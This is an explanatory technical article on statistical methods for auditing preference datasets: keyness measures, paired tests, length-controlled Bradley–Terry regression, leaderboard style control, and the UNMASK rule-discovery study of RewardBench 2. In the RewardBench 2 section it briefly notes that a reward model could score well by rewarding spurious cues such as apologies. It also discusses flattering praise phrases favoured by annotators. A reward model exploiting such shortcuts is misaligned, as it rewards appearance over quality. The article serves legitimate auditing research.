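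1. Take the word's share of occurrences in the chosen corpus, a/(a + b), and compute an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for it at the corrected level, 0.05/m.
2. Convert each end of the interval, π, to a log ratio with log₂[n₂π / (n₁(1 − π))].
3. If the resulting interval includes zero, set the score to zero. Otherwise, use the end nearer to zero.

LRC is the smallest difference compatible with the data after allowing for all the other candidates. With 50,000 candidates, *certainly* scores 0.48, *the* 0.03 and *heron* zero, which is probably the order an auditor would want. A word that never occurs in the rejected responses needs no special treatment, because the interval is defined for 8 out of 8 as well as for 600 out of 850. The praise phrase scores zero, and none of the measures so far shows an association between it and the label.

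### Counting responses instead of tokens

All these calculations treat a corpus as one long string of words. A word that occurs 40 times in one response counts as much as a word that occurs once in each of 40 responses, although the first may reflect one user's request and the second a habit. Dispersion is how evenly a word is spread over the texts of a corpus. Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, argue that ordinary keywords are often frequent but not widely dispersed, and so do not represent the texts they are supposed to describe.

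Their alternative, text dispersion keyness, keeps the G2 formula but changes what goes into the table. The top row becomes the number of texts that contain the word, and the second row the number that do not. When they compared this measure with four others on online travel blogs, they judged its keyword lists the best, both for how distinctive the words were of the blogs and for how widely the words applied. The manual for WordSmith Tools' *KeyWords* program describes the measure as an optional setting.

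For preference data, the texts are responses. The praise phrase appears in 900 of 10,000 chosen responses and 700 of 10,000 rejected ones, so the four counts are now 900, 700, 9,100 and 9,300.

| Counting unit | Chosen | Rejected | G2 | Log ratio | LRC (50,000 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 900 in 2.4 million | 700 in 2.0 million | 1.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Responses | 900 in 10,000 | 700 in 10,000 | 27.2 | 0.36 | 0.006 |

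The same 1,600 occurrences now give a G2 of 27.2, a value that chance alone would reach about twice in ten million tests. The token count had hidden the difference because chosen responses are 20% longer. Each response has only one opening, so the extra length added tokens to the chosen corpus without adding places where the phrase could occur.

Some keyness calculators leave the second row out of G2. For token counts, the omission makes no visible difference, but here it would reduce G2 from 27.2 to 25.1, because 8% of all responses contain the phrase and that makes the second row's contribution large enough to matter.

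LRC shows how close the result is to the limit after accounting for the number of candidates. The exact interval for 900 out of 1,600 has a lower end of 0.5011, just above one half, which gives the score of 0.006. The score would be zero with 100,000 candidates, and about 0.22 if the phrase had been the only candidate, chosen in advance. Because the number of candidates matters so much for a feature of this size, there is a strong argument for using the discovery set to draw up a shortlist. If the same counts came from a held-out set on which the auditor tested only 200 shortlisted items, LRC would be about 0.1.

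Counting responses also introduces a bias, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given word. Sönning warns that this inflates the score of whichever corpus has the longer texts. If a word occurs at random 350 times per million tokens in both corpora, it will appear in about 806 chosen responses and 676 rejected ones. This gives a response-level log ratio of 0.25 and a G2 of about 12, even though annotators and writers are indifferent to the word. Token counts are biased in the opposite direction for words that open a response. A greeting that opens 800 chosen and 800 rejected responses has a token-level log ratio of −0.26 and a G2 of 13, which wrongly suggests that it is typical of rejected responses.

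Sönning adds that the inflation does not systematically change the order of the words. That seems reasonable for academic verbs, which can occur anywhere in an article. It is less safe to assume this for a list that also includes openings and closings, because length inflates the scores of words that can occur anywhere but not the scores of openings and closings.

### The dispute over dispersion

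Gries welcomes the attention to dispersion but thinks that Egbert and Biber's measure discards too much, because it ignores how long each text is and how often the word occurs in it. He gives the example of a word that occurs six times in a corpus of 31,000 words divided into ten parts. In one version, it occurs twice in each of the three longest parts. In the other, it occurs in three of the shortest parts, four times in one and once in each of the other two. Egbert and Biber's measure is three texts for both versions. DP, a finer measure that is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 for a very uneven one, is 0.52 for the first version and 0.81 for the second.

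Wulff and Gries (2024), in *CLLT ‘versus’ Corpora and IJCL*, also report that in six widely used corpora, a word's frequency accounted for 91 to 96% of the variation in the number of texts that contained it. A list based on text counts would therefore still mostly reflect frequency.

In Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, the proposal is to keep three scores for each word. Frequency is how often the word occurs in the target corpus. Association is how strongly the word's occurrences favour the target over the reference. Dispersion is how evenly the word is spread through the target, minus how evenly it is spread through the reference. The last two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between two sets of proportions. For association, let p be the share of the word's occurrences that fall in the target corpus and q the target's share of all tokens:

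D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The formula shows why Gries objects to G2. The two terms of G2 for the word itself, including the factor of 2, come to 1.39 × (a + b) × D. G2 is therefore close to frequency multiplied by association, and you can't tell from a high value which of the two produced it.

Gries tested the three scores on the academic texts in the Brown corpus of American English, with the rest of the corpus as the reference. Thousands of words had a perfect association score because they occurred only in the academic texts, but they were words like *brucellosis* and *gyro-stabilized*. The top words by dispersion included *results*, *various*, *method* and *therefore*, which suit academic writing in general. The top 50 by G2 included *of*, *is* and *the*, along with *staining* and *bronchial*, each of which occurred about 30 times or more in a single file and nowhere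 else. Gries judged the lists by eye, with vocabulary for learners in mind, so the test is stronger evidence that the dimensions pick out different words than that any one list is best.

Sönning used 32 measures to rank verbs in about 140 million words of research articles against a similar amount of fiction, then checked the rankings against an external standard: whether 233 verbs from Paquot's established academic word list came near the top. The results favoured measures based on text dispersion and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the texts by how often they use a word and compares the ranks of the two corpora. This supports Egbert and Biber's measure in practice, whatever its theoretical shortcomings. However, Paquot's list drew on dispersion as well as frequency, which may have given dispersion measures an advantage.

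These studies deal with articles, blogs and books, and much of the disagreement disappears when the texts are short. Suppose all responses within a corpus are equally long. For a phrase that occurs once in each of 900 out of 10,000 responses, the divergence that Gries uses for dispersion is log₂(10,000/900), or 3.47. For 700 responses it is 3.84. The difference is log₂(900/700), or 0.36, which is the log ratio of the response counts. Before Gries rescales the scores, then, the difference in dispersion equals the simpler log ratio for any phrase that occurs at most once per response.

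The objection still applies to features that can repeat within a response. If 95% of both chosen and rejected responses contain at least one bullet point, the response count can barely distinguish them, even if the chosen ones average eight bullets and the rejected ones four. For bullets, bold text and exclamation marks, the auditor should record the number in each response and compare the two sets of numbers with the rank-sum test.

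The choice of text unit also affects the result. Egbert, Burch and Biber, in *Lexical dispersion and corpus design*, found that a word's dispersion in the British National Corpus depended strongly on how they divided the corpus, and they recommend units that are meaningful for the research question. The response is the obvious unit in preference data because annotators label whole responses.

### Permutation tests

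G2's cut-offs assume that every token is an independent draw, which isn't true of any real text. Someone who mentions a heron is likely to mention it again in the next sentence. Paquot and Bestgen criticise significance tests on whole-corpus counts for this reason, as the tests can't account for variation within a corpus. Sönning gives a hypothetical case with ten 2,000-word texts in each corpus, where a word occurs 130 times in the target and 22 times in the reference. The usual likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The rank-sum test, which treats each text as one observation, gives 0.022, and the test on text counts gives 0.155.

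*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) replaces the assumption about tokens with a simulation. The simulation keeps every text whole, repeatedly shuffles the labels that assign texts to the two corpora, and recalculates the keyness score after each shuffle. The p-value is the proportion of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as extreme as the real one. The method works with any score, so it can test the log ratio directly as well as G2.

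Mildenberger tried the permutation test on 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from two decades, with 193,170 distinct words. By the standard G2 test, about 40% of the words differed significantly between the decades at the 5% level. Mildenberger then assigned the transcripts to the two corpora at random, 100 times, so there were no real keywords to find. In most of these trials, the standard test still found far more than 5% of the words significant, whereas the permutation test usually did not. The size of the error depends on how unevenly each word is spread across the transcripts, so a stricter G2 threshold would not have fixed it.

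The test needs a lot of computing when there are many candidates. With N shuffles, the smallest two-sided p-value it can produce is 2/(N + 1), so reaching one in a million takes about two million shuffles. Mildenberger suggests eliminating most words with a first run of a few thousand shuffles, then doing a long run on the rest.

A more serious problem for preference data is that the test assumes neither corpus has systematically longer texts. Chosen responses are often longer, so a small p-value could reflect length instead of the word. The greeting that opened 800 responses on each side would get such a misleading p-value if the auditor tested its token-level log ratio. Shuffling also separates responses to the same prompt. Mildenberger mentions restricted shuffles that keep different kinds of text apart, and preference pairs allow the tightest restriction, comparing only within pairs.

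### Which measure to use on preference data

For a first pass, the best choice is LRC on response counts, with one pair per prompt and the candidate list fixed in advance. Response counts suit the data because an annotator accepts or rejects a whole response, so a phrase repeated ten times in it still belongs to only one judgement. LRC also produces a single ranking in which neither *the* nor *heron* can reach the top merely because of its frequency. Evert recommends text counts for LRC wherever they are suitable, and because chatbot responses are short, text counts lose little of the detail that Gries wants to preserve.

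The results should list the token-level log ratio beside the response-level one. If chosen responses are longer, the response-level ratio is too high for words that can occur anywhere, and the token-level ratio is too low for words that occur in openings. A word with a clear positive score on both is therefore unlikely to owe it to length alone. If a word scores high only on the response-level ratio, as the praise phrase does, its position in the responses should be checked. If it is nearly always in the first sentence, the response-level ratio is the better guide, but if it can occur anywhere, length may explain the whole score.

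A third useful column is the difference between the two proportions, which is 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02 for the praise phrase. Monroe and colleagues reject this measure for ranking because its random error is greatest for common words. But in the simplified DPO model of Moya and colleagues, this difference sets how fast a feature's weight grows at the start of training. A phrase found in 0.5% of chosen and 0.1% of rejected responses has a log ratio of 2.3, far above the praise phrase's 0.36, yet its difference is only 0.004, so in that model its weight starts to grow a fifth as fast as the praise phrase's. It is therefore better to use LRC to decide which differences are real, then rank those by the difference in proportions to decide which to investigate first.

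G2 is worth reporting because most published keyness studies use it and readers will want to compare results. It should not determine the order of the list, because in a dataset of several hundred thousand pairs, nearly every common word will have a large G2, even words whose rates differ by a percent or two.

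## Comparing within pairs and controlling for length

The measures so far treat the chosen and rejected responses as two separate corpora, which ignores that each chosen response is paired with a rejected response to the same prompt. A permutation test can use this pairing by shuffling the chosen and rejected labels only within pairs. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, a short formula gives the result without simulation.

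### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

The praise phrase in the invented dataset appears in 900 of the 10,000 chosen responses and 700 of the 10,000 rejected ones. Those totals don't show how often both responses to a prompt contain it. Suppose the pairs divide as follows:

| | Rejected has the phrase | Rejected lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen has the phrase | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Chosen lacks it | 200 | 8,900 | 9,100 |
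| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Swapping the labels makes no difference in the 500 pairs where both responses have the phrase or the 8,900 where neither does. Only the 600 discordant pairs matter. If the phrase had nothing to do with the label, each of them would be a coin toss. Let C be the number of pairs in which only the chosen response has the phrase, and R the number in which only the rejected one does. By chance, C would average (C + R)/2, with a variance of (C + R)/4. McNemar's statistic is the squared distance of C from that average, divided by the variance, which simplifies to:

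(C − R)² / (C + R)

The cut-offs are the same as for G2. With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, it is safer to use exact coin-toss probabilities. For the praise phrase, the statistic is 200²/600, or 66.7, compared with 27.2 for the unpaired G2.

Both tests use the same surplus of 200 responses but allow for different amounts of chance variation. Treating all 20,000 responses as independent gives the surplus a standard error of about 38. Pairing reduces it to √600, or about 24, because the prompt explains much of the variation. If the phrase appeared in one response independently of the other, about 63 pairs would have it in both, but 500 do. A user who asks for comments on a poem, for example, will probably get praise from almost any model, so such a prompt is no evidence of what annotators like.

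Comparing within pairs also changes the effect size. The phrase is 1.29 times as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones, but the chosen response is the one containing it in 400 of the 600 discordant pairs, which gives odds of 2 to 1. Evert's conservative log ratio, applied to these counts with the same allowance for 50,000 candidates, rises from 0.006 to about 0.4. The difference in proportions stays at 0.02, so in the simplified DPO model of Moya and colleagues the phrase's weight would still start to grow at the same rate.

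Pairing rules out the topic as an explanation for a win, but the topic can still change how much a feature matters. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous answers. Over all prompts, it found no detectable association between code blocks and winning. By task, a one-standard-deviation lead in code blocks was associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for coding requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests. The study sorted prompts with unvalidated keyword rules, so the exact figures are tentative, but an auditor should still run McNemar's test separately for each prompt type.

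For features that can appear more than once in a response, such as bullet points, the auditor can subtract the rejected response's count from the chosen one's and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the paired counterpart of the rank-sum test, to the differences.

### Pairs of nearly equal length

Chosen responses in the invented dataset average 240 tokens and rejected ones 200. Perhaps the models that praise the user also write longer answers, and annotators choose those answers for their length. One way to check is to compare only the pairs whose responses are about equally long.

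Suppose there are 3,000 such pairs, with discordant counts of 90 and 80. McNemar's statistic is 10²/170, or 0.59, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 44% of the time. The odds are now about 1.1 to 1, down from 2 to 1.

A small statistic can also mean that too few pairs remain to detect an effect. If the original odds of 2 to 1 had held, the 170 discordant pairs would have split into about 113 and 57, for a statistic of 19, so the subset was large enough to reveal an effect of that size. A weaker effect is still possible, since the 95% interval for the odds runs from about 0.8 to 1.5. The other 7,000 pairs have discordant counts of 310 and 120, or odds of 2.6 to 1, so nearly all of the phrase's advantage comes from pairs of unequal length.

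Matching can discard a lot of data. In their audit of emotion descriptions, Yang and colleagues counted two descriptions as matched if their lengths differed by less than 15% of the longer one. That left 310 of 1,625 pairs. Only one of the 574 pairs in an older version of the benchmark met the criterion. Matching on length also does not control for other confounders, such as generator identity.

### Regression on feature differences

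Regression can adjust for length without discarding pairs. For each pair, the auditor subtracts response B's value on every feature from response A's and fits

P(A beats B) = σ(γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + … + λΔ_length)

where each Δ is a difference and each γ, along with λ, is a weight to estimate. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. If a response's score r is a weighted sum of its features, then r(A) − r(B) is exactly the sum inside the brackets. Turner and Firth (2020), in *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, call versions like this "structured". The regression is in effect a very small reward model that has only the features the auditor named, and anyone can read its weights. With the praise phrase as the only feature, the weight is ln(400/200), or 0.69, and McNemar's statistic is the standard score test of whether that weight is zero.

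The formula has no intercept (constant term). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of every difference and should turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, but a constant would keep its sign and prevent this. If the auditor always enters the chosen response as A, then A wins every recorded comparison, and the model could fit all of these outcomes by making the constant as large as possible.

A constant in the regression is useful only if the dataset records which response the annotator saw on the left, because the constant then measures a preference for that position. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on users' votes, describes a correction of this kind in the May 2026 entry of its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and in those votes it found an advantage for the left-hand model and another for models from the same company as the model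 that wrote the earlier turns. It added a term to the regression for each advantage.

The form of the length term also matters. A raw difference of 20 tokens is trivial between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) therefore divides the difference by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Even then, the effect of length may not be linear. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. If the length term fits poorly, the regression will attribute some of the effect of length to features that are common in long answers. Sorting the pairs into bands by length difference, with a separate weight for each band, avoids assuming a linear effect.

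The auditor can also add one weight per generator to separate a feature from the models that use it. In the French data, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning without these weights and 11.0% higher odds with them. For average sentence length, the increase fell from 23.7% to 2.3% and was no longer significant.

Odds per standard deviation are hard to picture. *Automated Concept Discovery* uses a more readable effect size:

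 the average change in the predicted probability of winning when the feature switches from favouring one response to favouring the other, with the length difference unchanged. As the full title of *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) implies, the judges there are language models, but the same calculation works for human labels.

### Features that overlap

Bold text, headers and lists tend to appear in the same answers, so the weight of each depends on which others are in the regression. When Zilinskas and colleagues fitted each formatting feature alone, the gain in odds was 27.0% for bold, 22.3% for headers and 16.8% for lists. When they fitted all five formatting features together, the gains fell to 19.0%, 9.1% and 6.6%. Neither set of figures isolates a feature's own contribution, because the data contain too few answers with one feature but not the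 others.

Penalized regression makes such fits more stable. Suppose bold and headers always appeared together and jointly added 0.4 to a response's score. Weights of 0.4 and 0 would fit the data as well as 0.2 and 0.2, or 1.0 and −0.6. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that the fit minimizes. The three sums are 0.16, 0.08 and 1.36, so it gives the two features equal weights. The lasso uses the sum of the absolute weights instead, which is 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, so it rules out the third solution but doesn't distinguish between the first two. When real features overlap heavily, the lasso often keeps one and sets the others to zero, so a zero weight is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

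A penalty also helps with rare words. If a word has eight discordant pairs and the chosen response contains it in all eight, the best unpenalized weight is infinite. The penalty keeps it finite, much as Monroe and colleagues' imaginary occurrences do for unpaired counts.

The auditor can set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting on part of the discovery set and testing on the rest, with all pairs for a prompt on the same side of the split. The length and generator terms should be exempt from the penalty. If the length weight were shrunk, the weights of words typical of long answers would include part of the length effect.

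### Style control on public leaderboards

The best-known use of this regression is to rank models. In Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena), visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for one. In August 2024, LMSYS, which started it, introduced "style control", a regression with one weight per model, which gives the ranking, and one weight each for length, lists, headers and bold text. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

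Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. They ran a smaller arena with the same method, in which visitors compared models that AI agents had trained from one base model. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve it before a second round. The table gives the style weights from four fits.

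| Fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| LMArena, 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 0.169 | 0.294 | −0.007 | 0.223 |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117 | −0.007 |

A weight of 0.249 means that a one-standard-deviation lead in relative length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. In the two large fits, length has a much larger weight than formatting, partly because the features overlap. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

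The smaller arena had 795 usable votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, so its weights are imprecise. The first-round interval for length runs from −0.036 to 0.370. The weight for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero between rounds. Auditors should therefore estimate the weights from the dataset they are auditing instead of using Arena's.

The second row comes from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added emoji and tone to the regression. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.042 when the regression included only emoji and tone, and 0.029 when it also included length and formatting. As with the praise phrase, some of the tone's apparent advantage came from other features of the answers it appeared in, but here most of the weight remained.

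Other leaderboards control for different things. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for loading time, because answers stream in real time and one model may be slower. The fitted model showed that users tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale AI suggests they may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. *MedArena*, which collects clinicians' votes, controls for whether an answer has citations. Arena turned style control off by default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after finding that style had different effects there.

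### What a length control can hide

Longer responses contain more of almost everything. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Chatbot Arena votes, 38.8% of preferred answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of the others, but the preferred answers were also 20% longer. Without a length control, an auditor could mistake a preference for length for a preference for lists.

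With a length control, the auditor can make the opposite mistake and overlook a feature that annotators value. Suppose annotators like worked examples, and a typical example takes 80 words. If two answers are the same length and only one has an example, that answer has about 80 fewer words for everything else. The regression then measures whether an example is better than 80 words of other material, but the auditor wanted to know whether adding an example helps. If an example helps by making the answer more complete, it could get a weight near zero. LMSYS gives a similar case, in which step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

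How serious this is depends on how much text the feature adds. The praise phrase adds only a few words to an answer of about 240 tokens, so a length control can hardly hide its effect this way. A more likely explanation is that longer answers win and also tend to contain praise. For caveats, examples and list items, which consist of added text, the auditor can leave the feature's own words out of the length count. This still controls for the length of the rest of the answer, but doesn't penalise the feature for its own length.

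In the second round of *RSI Arena*, one model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below the reference model to 35 below. The longer answers may have been more useful, since many of the earlier ones were very short, or the length term may have removed too little of the voters' preference for length. The votes aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

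If style control mainly removed bias, controlled rankings should agree better than raw ones with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of their models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72. This fell to 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after also controlling for length and language. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although the interval for each change included zero. These results don't support the assumption that the adjusted ranking is closer to ability, but they don't show that the raw ranking is better either. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

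An audit should do the same and list each feature's weight with and without the length term. If the two weights differ greatly, the auditor should read examples of that feature to see whether the extra text is useful. A direct measure of quality would help more. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes an optional ranking, now offered by Arena, that checks the factual claims in each answer and gives accuracy a 25% weight. In a preference dataset with checkable answers, the auditor can add the difference in correctness between the paired answers to the regression, so that length no longer has to stand in for correctness.

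## What counts of words and patterns have found in preference data

No published audit appears to have applied G2, the log ratio or Monroe and colleagues' log-odds score to a standard preference dataset. Several studies have applied closely related measures to preference labels or to the output of models trained on them.

Researchers first counted words this way in other kinds of labelled data. In *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, Huang and Zhu (2021) searched ten sets of reasoning questions for words that skewed the labels of the examples containing them. The strongest in MNLI were *never*, *no* and *nothing*. The strongest in RACE, which contains multiple-choice reading questions, was *above*, presumably from answers such as "all of the above". They also compared each model's accuracy on examples with and without a given word. The gap for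 *never* varied by model, at 29 percentage points for FastText, a simple classifier, and 10 points for BERT.

### Patterns written as rules

A table of words can't contain "the response is longer than 300 words" or "the user asks for personal information and the response refuses". Ravuru and Srivastava get round this in UNMASK by having a language model write each candidate pattern as a one-line Python expression that is true or false for any text. The search has five steps:

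1. GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule does what its description says. GPT-4o rewrites the faulty rules, and software merges near-duplicates.
3. Software runs every rule on every example. On 70% of the data it applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the rule and the label were unrelated. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows for the number of rules, and a rule also needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
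4. The survivors have to pass again on the other 30%.
5. Software drops rules that predict the label poorly, groups rules that tend to match the same examples, and ranks the rest. The ranking gives equal weight to the log odds ratio, the coverage (the share of a label's examples that match) and the precision (the share of matches that have the label).

GPT-4o doesn't see the labels in the first step, so it can't choose candidates based on how well they fit the labels. The fourth step serves the same purpose as the held-out set in a keyness audit.

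As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on 5,000 examples from MNLI, where earlier researchers had found the main shortcuts. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and 172 remained after repairs and merging. The final ten included the known shortcuts, word overlap and negation. The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, matches examples with *always*, *all* or *every* in the first sentence and *never*, *none* or *no* in the second. It matched only 1% of contradictions, and neither BERT nor RoBERTa showed significant reliance on it. However, the test used just 27 examples and could easily have missed a modest effect.

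### RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the same five steps to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They searched each of its six subsets separately. The table shows how many rules passed and lists some of the strongest.

| Subset | Rules that passed | Example | Typical of | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| | | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
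| Safety | 61 | Personal-information prompt and a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 |
| | | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| | | "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Bulleted list of fewer than ten words | Chosen | 4.35 |
| | | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
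| Precise_IF | 0 of 95 | | | |

The odds ratios are easier to interpret alongside the precision. Half of the Math responses that contain "step by step" are chosen. With an odds ratio of 3.75, this implies that about 21% of the responses without the phrase are chosen, so the phrase is informative despite its precision of only 50%.

The figure of 161 needs the most care because that rule has a precision of 1.00, so apparently no rejected response in the validation data matched it. The plain odds ratio would then be infinite, and 161 presumably reflects a correction for the zero, much like Hardie's 0.5. The rule is also a poor candidate for a spurious feature, because the safety label was probably meant to reward declining to reveal personal information. Apologetic language is a stronger candidate, since saying sorry doesn't make a refusal safer.

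Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the Math result as evidence that a didactic opening is rewarded over correctness. The counts don't establish this, because the test doesn't control for which model wrote a response, and a sentence as specific as "let me help you solve this step by step" could easily be the habit of a model that solves more problems. The test doesn't control for length either, and many of the Focus rules, such as more than five colons or the phrase "In summary,", could be partly measuring length.

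In Ties, where a question can have several right answers, one of the 195 rules matches the names of the *Harry Potter* houses and has an odds ratio of 3.6 for chosen responses. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to topic-specific noise, but the names may be correct answers to one of the prompts. The rule passed replication, but a rule that is specific to one prompt can pass whenever that prompt's examples fall on both sides of the split.

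None of Ravuru and Srivastava's rules passed in Precise_IF, the subset that tests whether responses follow exact instructions. They can't tell whether the subset lacks surface cues or has cues that their rules can't express. A null result is plausible because the right format changes with every prompt. For example, a response of exactly three paragraphs is good only if the user asked for three.

RewardBench 2 tests reward models, so these counts show how a reward model could score well by relying on spurious features. For example, a model that simply rewarded apologies would do well on parts of Safety. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model does this.

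### Rules compared with single words

Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, to compare features found with simple word statistics to those proposed by a language model. If the word statistics turned up the same features, there would be little reason to pay for the language model's proposals. Classifiers trained on CivilComments often treat the mention of a religion or ethnic group as a sign of toxicity.

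The researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI) for the word statistics. PMI measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. With two labels, plain PMI ranks words in the same order as the log ratio, so this is probably the closest thing to a direct test of keyness. They used the top features from each method to reduce BERT's reliance on shortcuts, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups. Each group combines one of the two labels with one of eight identities, such as Christian or Black.

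Their first debiasing method retrains only the classifier's last layer, on data balanced across the features.

| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 58.97 ± 1.32 |
| PMI, top ten words | 64.80 ± 6.91 |
| Language model's rules, no validation | 65.10 ± 4.21 |
| PMI words that passed validation | 68.19 ± 0.85 |
| UNMASK | 71.84 ± 1.94 |

Validating the word list added more than three points and made the result much more stable across the three training runs. This is a good reason to test keywords on held-out data.

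UNMASK's 3.65-point lead is less clear. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to the richer patterns that a language model can propose, because both lists went through the same statistical filter. But the nine features behind the UNMASK figure had also passed a test of whether BERT used them. With all ten features that passed the statistical filter, accuracy was 70.67 ± 2.79, which overlaps with the result for validated words.

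The order reversed under another debiasing method, product of experts. This method trains the classifier together with a small model that sees only the listed features, so that the classifier gains less from learning them. Accuracy on the worst of the 16 groups was 69.34% with the PMI words and 65.96% with UNMASK's features. Average accuracy across the groups was nearly equal, at 78.07% and 77.64%. UNMASK's features made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments that mention an identity and less accurate on toxic ones.

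The contents of the two lists differ more than these accuracies do. All ten of the top PMI words were insults, whereas the UNMASK rules covered six of the eight identities. Insults are real evidence of toxicity, so PMI had ranked legitimate features above spurious ones. The same could happen in preference data if annotators mostly reward accuracy. Words that accompany accurate answers could fill the top of a keyness list, and an auditor who stopped after ten words would miss any words associated with flattery further down.

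### Strong associations that a model ignores

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, where they expected to find no shortcuts. The ten highest-ranked rules for each set matched words such as *stupid*, *terrible* and *superb*, and their odds ratios averaged 4.94 for SST-2 and 5.14 for IMDB. These associations are stronger than most of those in MNLI.

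Five of the SST-2 rules and eight of the IMDB rules matched enough reviews to test whether BERT relied on them. When the researchers rewrote reviews to remove the words but keep the sentiment, BERT's predictions changed by an average of only 0.26 percentage points for SST-2 and 0.67 for IMDB. None of the 13 rules had a significant effect. Their explanation is that words like *terrible* are how people express the sentiment that the label records. BERT can evidently infer the sentiment from the rest of the review when one such word is missing.

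This was a single training run of one model, but it is a useful warning against judging features only by the size of their association with a label. By that measure, *terrible* in a film review looks at least as suspicious as *never* in MNLI, although only *never* is a shortcut.

### The words that tuned models overuse

These counts don't show which words a policy picks up from preference training. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares a model's output before and after such training. Juzek and Ward gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and had each version continue them. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the instruct version had also been through instruction tuning, safety training and DPO. The base version's continuations came to 2.3 million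 words and the instruct version's to 2.2 million.

The instruct version used *nuanced* 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. The verb *underscore* rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, and *firstly* from 2.4 to 119.2. Of the 814 words that the instruct version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more frequent in its output than in the real, human-written second halves of the abstracts.

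Juzek and Ward ranked the words by percentage increase, which gives the same order as the log ratio and is just as unreliable for rare words. Most of their top 20 had a base rate of 0.6 per million, or one or two occurrences in the whole base corpus. The list includes *theanine* (an amino acid found in tea), *flake* and *radar*. *Radar* has a log ratio of 4.75, almost as high as 4.87 for *underscore*. Juzek and Ward traced it to several abstracts about radar, in which the instruct version kept using the word and the base version did not. Counting the abstracts that contain each word would have shown how few were responsible for a high score.

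The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two versions differ in other ways. Juzek and Ward argue that no one has shown that instruction tuning or safety training causes overuse of words. That makes preference training a plausible cause, but a lack of evidence for the other two doesn't rule them out.

### The rating experiment

Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, working from keywords. They scored each version by adding up its overused words, weighting each word by its percentage increase. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one. The high-scoring versions averaged 105 words and the low-scoring ones 104. They left out any version containing *delve* or any of 20 other words that had become known as signs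 of AI writing.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. They excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

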